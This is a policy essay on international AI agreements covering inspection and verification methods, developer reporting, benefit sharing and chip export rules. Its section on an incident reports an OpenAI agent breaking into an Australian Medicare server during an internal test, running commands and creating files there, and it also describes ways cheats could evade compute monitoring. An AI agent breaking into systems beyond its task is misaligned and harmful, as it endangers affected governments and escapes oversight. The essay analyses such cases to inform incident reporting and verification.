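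The two inspection regimes suggest other terms for an AI agreement. It could limit how long any restriction lasts and require the country that imposed it to justify an extension, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that banks return slowly after a listing ends. It could send technical details to the authorities that need them and publish a short summary, much as ICAO does. It could also inspect countries with frontier developers first. Small countries would be more willing to admit inspectors if they had already seen the United States and China do so, and the inspectors would start where a failure could do the most harm.

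## What can an AI agreement disclose and check without exposing secrets?

If inspections began in the countries that host frontier developers, inspectors would enter buildings where companies keep their most valuable secrets and some governments run military software. Inspectors could use existing methods to count the chips and interview staff without learning much about the models. Checking what the chips compute without revealing it to a rival depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to work against a determined cheat. Reporting incidents requires no new technology, but it needs a clear deadline and someone to respond to the reports.

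### Who needs to see what

Calls for "transparency" in AI can mean disclosing the rules, whether states obey them, developers' safety evidence, or incidents. Each kind of information has a different audience and does different damage if it reaches the wrong people.

The public should be able to read the rules and learn who proposed them, who objected and why. Governments that could not afford to send anyone to the negotiations need this record as much as citizens do. Publication does little harm, except for test questions. A developer that has the exact questions can train a model to pass them, so an agreement could publish what a test measures and what counts as a pass but leave the questions with the testers. Negotiators also need some private meetings, where they can try out a concession without having to defend it at home right away.

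All parties need to know whether each state keeps its promises, because few will accept limits that others ignore. A public summary could show whether a country has registered its large data centres, admitted inspectors and corrected the faults they found. Floor plans and details of security weaknesses should stay with the inspectors and the host government, because this information would help a thief or an enemy air force. Even a summary can hurt a poor country if investors treat a missing report as a sign of danger, as banks do when a country is on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list.

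Developers' safety evidence includes test results and descriptions of safeguards. A health ministry choosing a model needs to know which dangers the developer tested for, in which languages, and whether anyone outside the company checked. It does not need the full test transcripts, some of which are dangerous in themselves. For example, if a model correctly explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, someone could use the transcript as instructions. Only inspectors or specialised institutes should see such material, preferably on the developer's premises.

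News of an incident should reach the affected government within hours, and other governments soon afterwards if the same fault could harm them. The public can usually wait until engineers have fixed the fault, because an early announcement helps other attackers find it. People need to know sooner if they can protect themselves, for example by ignoring a medical system's advice on doses.

### Why states refuse inspectors

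Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspections that could remove the fear of cheating would also reveal information an adversary could use. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base.

In the model, one state can arm in secret and another can watch it. The watching state either offers a deal or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The watched state decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to fund a weapons effort that may fail. Monitors sometimes miss an effort but never report one that does not exist. A deal holds only if monitoring reveals enough to deter the watched state from cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned.

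Some invented numbers show how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the inspected state gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. It will keep its promise if:

chance of detection × 40 ≥ chance of escaping detection × 60

This means monitors must have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state. Breaking the deal would be worth 30 without inspections, and more as inspectors learn more. The table compares a case where inspectors learn few other secrets with one where they learn many.

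| Chance of detection | Inspected state's expected gain from cheating | Inspecting state's gain from breaking the deal, few secrets exposed | Same, many secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 60% | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| 80% | −20 | 50 | 70 |
| 90% | −30 | 52.5 | 75 |

If inspections expose few secrets, any chance of detection between 60 and 80 per cent gives both states a reason to keep the deal. If inspections expose many secrets, the inspecting state is tempted to break the deal once the chance of detection rises above 40 per cent. The inspected state still gains by cheating at that point, so no level of inspection works for both. The full model also includes future rounds, the cost of arming and how quickly arming succeeds, but it has the same conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

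Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. A deal can also work without inspectors if each side can watch the other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

Iraq is the most sobering of their cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. Case histories like these show that governments worried about the trade-off, but not how many deals it prevented. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, and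 Vaynman has since returned to the subject. She argues in her new book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### What inspectors would see in a data centre

The trade-off is mild for some AI checks and severe for others. A rival that knows how many chips are in a building can work out roughly how much computing power the owner has, but it can often estimate that from the electricity supply anyway. A rival that sees the code and data on those chips can learn how to build the same model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore regard declaring who owns the chips as much less sensitive than declaring how they are used. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where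 their nuclear bases were, even though this also helped each side target the other's bases.

Where armed forces or intelligence agencies share a data centre with commercial customers, even letting inspectors walk past the racks could seem too risky. Governments could reduce the problem by moving secret work to separate buildings, but they would then have to convince others that nobody trains an undeclared frontier model there.

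Model weights are the hardest case because they are so easy to copy, but an inspector can test a model without taking a copy. A technique called confidential computing could keep the secrets of both sides:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the inspectors encrypt their test questions.
2. Both sides examine the program that will run the test and agree to it.
3. Security features in the chip let only that program unlock the weights and the questions.
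4. The program releases a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature that shows where it came from.

A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, and a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so a million tests could reveal at most about one eight-millionth of the file. A result may still be a secret if it shows that a rival's model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these testing systems, so neither the US nor China is likely to trust them with its best models yet.

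When a developing country hosts a foreign company's data centre, the secrets belong to the company or its customers, and the host government may have no legal right to show inspectors around. Kazakhstan or Kenya would find it easier to write a right of entry into the licence before construction than to demand one once the servers are running.

### Which checks work today

Baker and colleagues divide checking large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of chips for several months, into four parts. Inspectors must find out whether a developer ran the programs it declared, whether those programs complied with the rules, whether known data centres ran anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. Anyone who wants to cheat will choose the part where they are least likely to be caught, so if inspectors catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden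 data centres, they will build a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks that could back each other up: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. The first three still have unsolved technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods and similarly finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the furthest from being ready.

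The table sets out the main methods. Its last column is a rough judgement, based on the staff and access that each method requires.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Burden on a host with few inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that go missing between factory and data centre | Needs engineering work but no new science | Low: owners file records and officials check a sample |
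| Location by signal delay | A chip that has left its declared area | Needs engineering work; not yet in use for export checks | Low: runs remotely |
| On-site inspection | Missing, fake or undeclared chips | Ready | High: trained staff, travel and a legal right of entry |
| Workload checks outside the chip | Large training runs that nobody declared | Basic versions work if the company cooperates | High: specialists and secure computers |
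| Metering inside the chip | Total computation performed | Needs research, then years to spread | Low to operate, but old chips may need replacing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Ready, with uncertain results | Moderate: interpreters, lawyers and protection for witnesses |

A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identity and records its movements from the factory onwards. It suits poorer countries because most of the work happens elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. If the registry starts at those factories, a country like Zambia has to record only the chips that arrive there.

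The registry would miss many chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, although it searched only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-type chips, but may miss smaller ones. They may therefore miss a site with 5,000 chips, which is large enough to matter under Baker and colleagues' definition. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first check to fail as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

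Measuring signal delay is a cheap way to check whether a registered chip is where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre, where signals are slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse, because they have to be switched on to reply.

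Importing countries may still object, because a chip that confirms its location to a foreign server could, with additional features, also be shut down remotely. Ansari expects these countries to resist giving a few producers that power, and points out that the nuclear inspectorate cannot switch off anybody's reactor. Negotiators seeking Brazil's consent could allow location checks and either forbid remote shutdown or require several countries to approve it.

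On-site inspectors can see more than any remote system, but they can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers illegally to China and showed inspectors dummies with the original manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. They also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check identities and confirm that the machines work, as well as read the labels.

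Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2 per cent of the 10,000 chips in a data centre are missing or fake, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Two or three people could check that many in a short visit if they had a reliable list to sample from. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, or to walk through the building with a video camera while an auditor directs them. Video saves travel, but AI can now fake a convincing tour.

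Even the United States is short of export inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of the work. Several African governments could share a team, as some do with aviation inspectors. But if the data centre's owner chose and paid the auditor directly, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems, so the fee should go through a common fund.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

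Software can often tell a training run from other work, such as a weather forecast, by analysing power use, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested such software against people who try to disguise their work.

Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and the software makes errors at the same rate for both kinds of job. It would correctly flag nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A country with three specialists could spend months investigating the false alarms. It would need a higher threshold for alarms, or an international team to screen them first.

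A stricter method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. Inspectors choose an interval at random and rerun it on a secure computer that both sides trust. If the result does not match the next saved copy, the record is false. A match confirms what the developer declared but not that it declared everything, so inspectors must also compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, which avoids the need to attach a device to every chip.

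A meter inside each chip would count its calculations more directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to use it. Rules that depend on such meters are therefore unlikely to work before the early 2030s.

Employees can reveal some violations much sooner. Many people work on a frontier model, and any engineer who knows that the company skipped a test can report it without handing over code. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well these would work, because a small, loyal group might keep quiet. American intelligence learned about much of Iraq's hidden programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel, which no treaty can plan for. Staff at a data centre in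 Nairobi may also know nothing about models that engineers in California control remotely. The most useful witnesses would usually be in the developer's home country, so they need legal protection there and a confidential way to reach the international body.

None of these methods can show whether a rule is any good. Inspectors might prove that a model passed the required safety test, but the test itself might have missed the danger.

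### What developers have reported under the Hiroshima process

Until inspections exist, governments depend largely on what developers write about themselves. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

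The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, responds to incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research and supports wider social aims. The answers mainly describe procedures. For example, a company may explain that it hires outsiders to attack its models before release, but not say what they found or whether it delayed the release. The OECD does not verify the claims.

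About 20 organisations reported in the first round, in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank from Japan. Smaller firms and a school in South Korea also reported, so not every report came from a frontier developer. Almost none came from developing countries. No major developer from China, India, Africa or Latin America reported, which left out companies whose open-weight models are popular in poorer countries.

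The reports still have some value for a small regulator. They are free, and their common questions make it easier to notice when one supplier answers vaguely and another precisely. The companies decide what to include, so the reports expose few secrets but are also weak evidence of safety. A short additional section on test results by language would help a hospital in Nairobi more than another page on corporate governance. Outside testers could confirm a few of the frontier developers' answers each year without publishing the underlying data.

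### The 84 days before Australia heard

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read internal files and created a small test file there.

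The break-in took place on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing records of its agents' behaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

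OpenAI emailed its warning to a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 am, and staff saw it the next afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes a minister admitting that staff checked the inbox only once a day, and says the inbox tended to attract hoaxes. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

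| Stage | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to discovery by OpenAI | 54 | Monitoring agents while they work |
| Discovery to the first email | 30 | A notification deadline |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A contact point with staff on duty |

If developers had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been due by 14 August, 27 days before it was sent on 10 September. That rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give companies a reason not to look, so an agreement should require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet. OpenAI said its review covered billions of test and training runs, which suggests that searching the records afterwards is hard.

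As far as anyone knows, the delay caused no further harm. But the hole in the server stayed open for those 27 days, and a criminal could have found it too. Evidence could also have been lost. If the server had kept its activity logs for 60 days, a warning on 14 August, 57 days after the break-in, would have left three days to save the relevant entries, but by 10 September they would have been deleted.

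The deadline would have to apply to a first, incomplete notice. OpenAI was still checking the facts in August, and a company can always claim it needs more time. Within three days, the company could report which system its agent entered and how, then send corrections later. The agreement would also need to cover incidents without proven injury. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But the definition depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare case would probably not have counted, and any report would have gone to an office in California. For cross-border cases, unauthorised entry into a government system should be enough to require a notice to that government.

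On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, with six cases. The Medicare break-in was not among them, because incidents that affect outsiders follow what the company calls a "Slow Track". OpenAI had good reason to keep the details from the public while the server was vulnerable, but not from the Australian government. The tabled messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready, so a rule could give the affected government a short, fixed period to repair its system before publication.

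Harsh penalties could discourage companies from searching their records if they expect the same punishment for a prompt warning as for concealment. OpenAI found the break-in itself, and Australia had not detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators were also to find out why government systems had missed it. Australia is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, as it is entitled to do, but penalties could be lighter for a developer that reports on time and much heavier for one that knowingly stays silent.

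### If it had happened to a smaller country

Australia's wealth and influence helped it a great deal after it was warned, though they did not get it an earlier warning. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese says Altman admitted that the company's procedures were not good enough. Australian specialists confirmed the fault within days of seeing the email. The government set up a taskforce that included its signals intelligence agency and its AI Safety Institute. Its plan to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 gives OpenAI a further reason to cooperate.

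Lesotho might have received the same email. If nobody checked the inbox, or whoever read the message thought it was a hoax, the security hole could have stayed open for months. A ministry without its own security team would have had to accept OpenAI's word that the agent had touched no patient records. The ministry could complain, but a company that earns little in Lesotho could answer slowly with almost no consequences. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not help a third country.

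An agreement could give Lesotho rights that do not depend on its importance to OpenAI. The developer would have to notify both the affected government and a common incident office, which would telephone that government until somebody confirmed that they understood the notice. The office could lend investigators and require the developer to hand over its records of what the agent did. If the developer refused, its home government would be answerable to the other parties. In incidents like this one, the home government would usually be the United States or China, so Lesotho's rights would have little effect unless those two governments accepted the duty.

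## What can be shared with developing countries without spreading dangerous capabilities?

Most of what developing countries ask for would do little to spread dangerous capabilities. Training, money, internet connections and narrow tools such as flood warnings can help people without giving anyone a model that could help build a weapon. The strongest general-purpose models are harder to share safely. A company that runs one on its own servers can look for misuse and cut off criminals, but it can just as easily cut off a health ministry. Publishing the weights would let the ministry keep a copy permanently, but it would let criminals do the same.

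### Seven things to share

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to a technology, its products or its revenue. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides it into sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from AI. The table splits these categories further. Its ratings are rough judgements based partly on the paper's analysis.

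| What a country receives | Development gain | Misuse risk | Can the provider withdraw it? | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services, such as flood warnings | Quick help with one problem | Low if the tool does only one task | Usually | High for that service |
| Access to hosted models | Many uses without buying chips | Moderate, because the provider can monitor and block users | Yes, at once | High |
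| Compute | Local research, training and adaptation | Rises with the number of chips | Rented chips, yes; purchased chips, with difficulty | High for renters, lower for owners |
| Open weights | Local adaptation, with data kept at home | High for the strongest models, low for ordinary ones | No | Low for existing copies |
| Training data | Better results in local languages | Usually low, but high for some biological data | No, once copied | Low |
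| Skills | Staff who can choose, adapt and test systems | Low for most courses | No | Low, unless the course teaches one company's products |
| Money | Whatever the country needs most | Depends on what it buys | Future payments only | On donors' budgets |

Hosted access costs little per use, although a subscription can be too expensive for an individual. In early 2025, ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country, though OpenAI later introduced a cheaper plan, first in India. A ministry that pays by use spends much less per person. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and in early 2025 one leading model cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If a nurse's question and notes came to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500, the consultation would cost about 1.4 cents, and a million consultations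 would cost $13,500. Electricity, phones and a reliable connection would cost far more. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite.

The provider of a hosted model can refuse dangerous requests, limit how far customers modify the model and suspend those who break the rules. To do this, it has to see at least some of what users type, so if a health ministry adopts the model, a foreign company may end up holding sensitive questions about patients. The ministry could ask for local servers and short storage times, but it would need a way to check that the company kept its promises.

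Compute is more flexible, because local developers can use it to train a speech model, run somebody else's model or do other research. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool computers, as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud services for certain users. The owner of a shared pool can also check for dangerous work, for example by approving a project that needs 50 chips with few questions but asking for a detailed plan from anyone who wants thousands. However, donated chips may sit idle if the recipient lacks engineers, data or electricity. Most countries cannot realistically build factories for advanced chips, but they have a better chance of building an industry in packaging chips or running data centres.

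The risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what the model adds to those people can already download. Another translation model or a general model weaker than those already public adds very little, but the first model to give an amateur useful help with a pathogen could add a great deal. An agreement could therefore leave ordinary open-weight releases alone and require outside testing only for models with capabilities clearly beyond theirs. The developer could offer supervised access to such a model during testing.

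Data can solve problems that a bigger model may not, such as poor answers in languages with little text online. The Aya project, run by the Canadian company Cohere, collected data in dozens of such languages and published it. A country that owns valuable recordings or records might prefer a data trust, which licenses them to developers in return for part of the revenue. Skills are the hardest benefit to take back, but skilled people can leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there, so anyone planning a training programme also needs to consider jobs for its graduates.

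Money gives the recipient the most choice, since a government that needs power lines more than chatbots could spend it on power lines. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries. Both plans need shareholders or taxpayers in rich countries to give up large sums for people abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

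Small countries might get better terms by negotiating together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. If this body kept copies of frontier models, thieves would have one more place to steal them from. It could avoid most of that risk by buying access to hosted models in bulk and commissioning narrow tools.

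Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be unnecessary, because prices are falling and people in most countries can already download good models. That is a reason to spend public money where companies have little to gain, such as on rural connections, less common languages and tests of how models perform in local clinics.

### Who has the computing power

The United States and China control far more compute than any other country, and Saudi Arabia's minister put their joint share at 90 per cent. This share is hard to check, partly because chips and their owners may be in different countries. For example, Microsoft's data centre in Johannesburg could be counted as African by location or American by ownership. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI, which leaves about 160 UN members without one.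 American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the AI data centres that other organisations could use, which may be where the minister's figure came from. No count is complete, because researchers do not know where most frontier chips are.

Few countries need an equal share of computing power. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but running or adapting an existing one costs much less. An open-weight model that takes up one terabyte fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. In practice, a university would need two servers with eight chips each, which would cost $600,000 if the price is $300,000 per server. A few hundred chips that local developers can rely on would probably do more for Zambia than an attempt to train its own frontier model.

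### American chip rules from 2025 to 2026

Whether Zambia can buy advanced AI chips depends heavily on the US government, because nearly all of the most advanced ones use American technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) lists 18 allies, all of them rich, that could buy almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. These included China and Russia, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

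About 120 countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya, fell in between. Each could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, with further allowances for approved companies. A government could double its limit by aligning its security and export rules with those of the United States. The rule was an early attempt to exchange access for safeguards, offering chips and models to destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025).

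Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that small orders would not have needed a licence under the US rule, so it would hardly have affected a university in a poor country. The rule mattered more to middle-income countries that wanted to host large data centres. Nvidia objected that the bureaucracy would damage America's own lead.

The limits never took effect because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Exporters still needed licences for about 40 countries under older controls, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Kazakhstan and Vietnam were on that list when Washington drew it up in 2023. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, made it easier to sell certain chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing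 Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for those chips.

The US rule released on 16 November took effect three days later and formally cancelled the diffusion rule, as BIS confirms. It also removed the 2025 control on exporting the unpublished weights of very large models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American developer can therefore place its closed model in a foreign data centre more easily than the diffusion rule would have allowed, but the chips are subject to tighter controls.

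Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, the middle-income countries that the current rule newly singles out, lost the most. The diffusion rule would have given each of them a known quota of chips. Now a local buyer needs a licence for each purchase and cannot be sure of getting any. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects to be delayed by months and says lenders may hold back money until they know when the chips will arrive. The current rule has much less effect on firms that rent from American cloud companies, so it gives buyers a reason to rent, which makes them more dependent than any other arrangement.

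The United States does have a smuggling problem. Hendrichs said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. A safety agreement that relied on counting chips would also need to prevent such leaks.

Poorer countries outside the listed groups can still buy chips without a licence for the destination itself, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may add more countries. Data centres everywhere must also now keep track of their customers, because suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or an embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips, an estimate it attributes to TechCrunch.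 A data centre in Nairobi with 2,000 such chips could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company, but it would need permission to rent out 800. If it cannot tell its supplier who owns its customers, the supplier must assume that the restriction applies.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the embargoed countries, several of which are among the poorest in the world. A Haitian or Congolese company that rents chips abroad therefore faces the same limit as a Chinese one. The main exception covers systems that only recommend products, services or content, so an online shop could qualify but a medical service could not. Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Affected governments could ask by then for an exemption for hospitals, universities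 and small research clusters.

### What China offers

China presents itself as the more generous partner. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models, but a ministry that downloads a model has no guarantee that the company will publish the next one. Chinese models also tend to follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, so an education ministry would want to test one before using it in schools.

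The ministry still needs chips to run the model. Huawei showed a large system built from its own AI chips at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Greek news site Infocom. If Huawei could make enough of these chips for export, China could offer both models and hardware, and American licences would matter less.

At the same conference, President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 130 or so members of the Group of 77. Kenya alone hopes to train four times the five-year total by 2027. Infocom describes the places as training and seminars, so some courses may be short. Eight well-chosen officials a year could still make a difference to a small regulator.

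Xi also promised centres for applying AI, run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a plan to bring China's Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Mazu may be the most useful of these offers for countries prone to floods or cyclones, and it would be hard to misuse. Countries that adopt it should keep their own forecasters and weather data in case the service stops.

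None of these offers is known to impose safety duties on the recipient. This makes them attractive, but it also means China is not using them to win support for safety rules.

### A voluntary UN fund

A common fund could let countries buy from either side. In 2024, a group of experts advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI with independent governance. Governments, companies and foundations could contribute money or resources such as computing time, and the fund would pay for shared computers, data, training and testing. UN members then asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary funding options for AI capacity building. Guterres has since given a target of $3 billion.

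The fund was still a proposal in mid-2026, and governments have often preferred their own programmes. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners promised $100 million for AI-driven development in Africa. The next year, the United States announced another $100 million for AI in developing countries. Both promises predate Guterres's target and together equal less than 7 per cent of it.

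Three billion dollars divided among 130 countries would give each about $23 million. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server and network, this would buy 575 chips and leave nothing for electricity or staff. The same sum would pay 115 specialists $40,000 a year for five years. Most countries would need both chips and specialists, so a fund of this size could start a national programme but not support it for long.

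Counting gifts in kind at list price would make total contributions look larger than they are. If a cloud company donated computing time with a list price of $10 million, the gift might cost the company only $3 million and bring it new customers. With a cash grant, the recipient could buy from a rival or hire engineers instead. A board like the Multilateral Fund's, split equally between donors and recipients, would prevent a large donor from sending all the money to its own suppliers.

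### Should access depend on safety commitments?

Sharing benefits could also help persuade governments to accept safety duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing as an incentive for countries not at the forefront of AI to join a treaty. If only members receive a benefit, a country has a reason to comply even if it could attract business with weaker rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

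Sharing could also slow a race between countries, because a government that expects part of the gains has less reason to take risks to build its own frontier model. But Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology can help a country that was far behind catch up enough to think it can win, and so join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money or finished services carries less of this risk than sharing chips and training methods.

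Open weights weaken the incentive. A country gains from accepting the conditions only if:

value of conditional access − value of the best free alternative > cost of the safety duties

Suppose access to a frontier model is worth $50 million a year to a country, the best open-weight model is worth $42 million, and the duties attached to frontier access cost $5 million. The frontier model is worth $8 million more, so the country accepts the duties. If a new open-weight model is worth $47 million, the difference falls to $3 million, which is less than the duties cost, and the country does better to refuse. A Chinese company that publishes a good open-weight model can therefore make countries less willing to accept American conditions, even if it doesn't intend to.

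Free, downloadable models weaken the conditions that can be attached to sharing AI, but this matters less for the countries whose compliance is most important. A government planning a data centre with tens of thousands of chips has no free substitute for them, and an unregulated training run is also more likely to happen on its territory. Money and emergency help have no free substitute either. Conditions on large chip shipments would therefore have more effect than conditions on chatbot use.

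The other objection is that such conditions are coercive. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict a technology that companies would otherwise have sold, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also share a model, wait until hospitals and tax offices relied on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. Even a genuine safety measure, such as a chip that reports how its owner uses it, can limit what a country does with the help it receives.

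The November chip rule comes close to the first pattern. American officials reviewing a licence for one of the five countries will consider how well that country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Vanguard USA adds that Washington could impose import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. These conditions are meant to keep chips from China and do not require anyone to test a model. Brazil, which has joined China's new AI organisation, could reasonably see them as pressure to choose a side.

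Conditions on sharing would be easier to defend if they applied only to the resources that create the danger. A country that received thousands of chips might have to report who uses them, while one that received flood warnings or teachers would face no conditions. An agreement could let an independent panel settle disputes and could require providers to give a year's notice before withdrawing a public service. If a user caused serious harm, the provider could suspend that user immediately without cutting off the rest of the country.

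Some safeguards also benefit the recipient countries, which have less money to recover from an attack. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of three parts of benefit sharing, along with redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. A government may find a safety obligation more acceptable as part of such a package than as a condition of receiving help.

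### Does rapid adoption deepen dependence?

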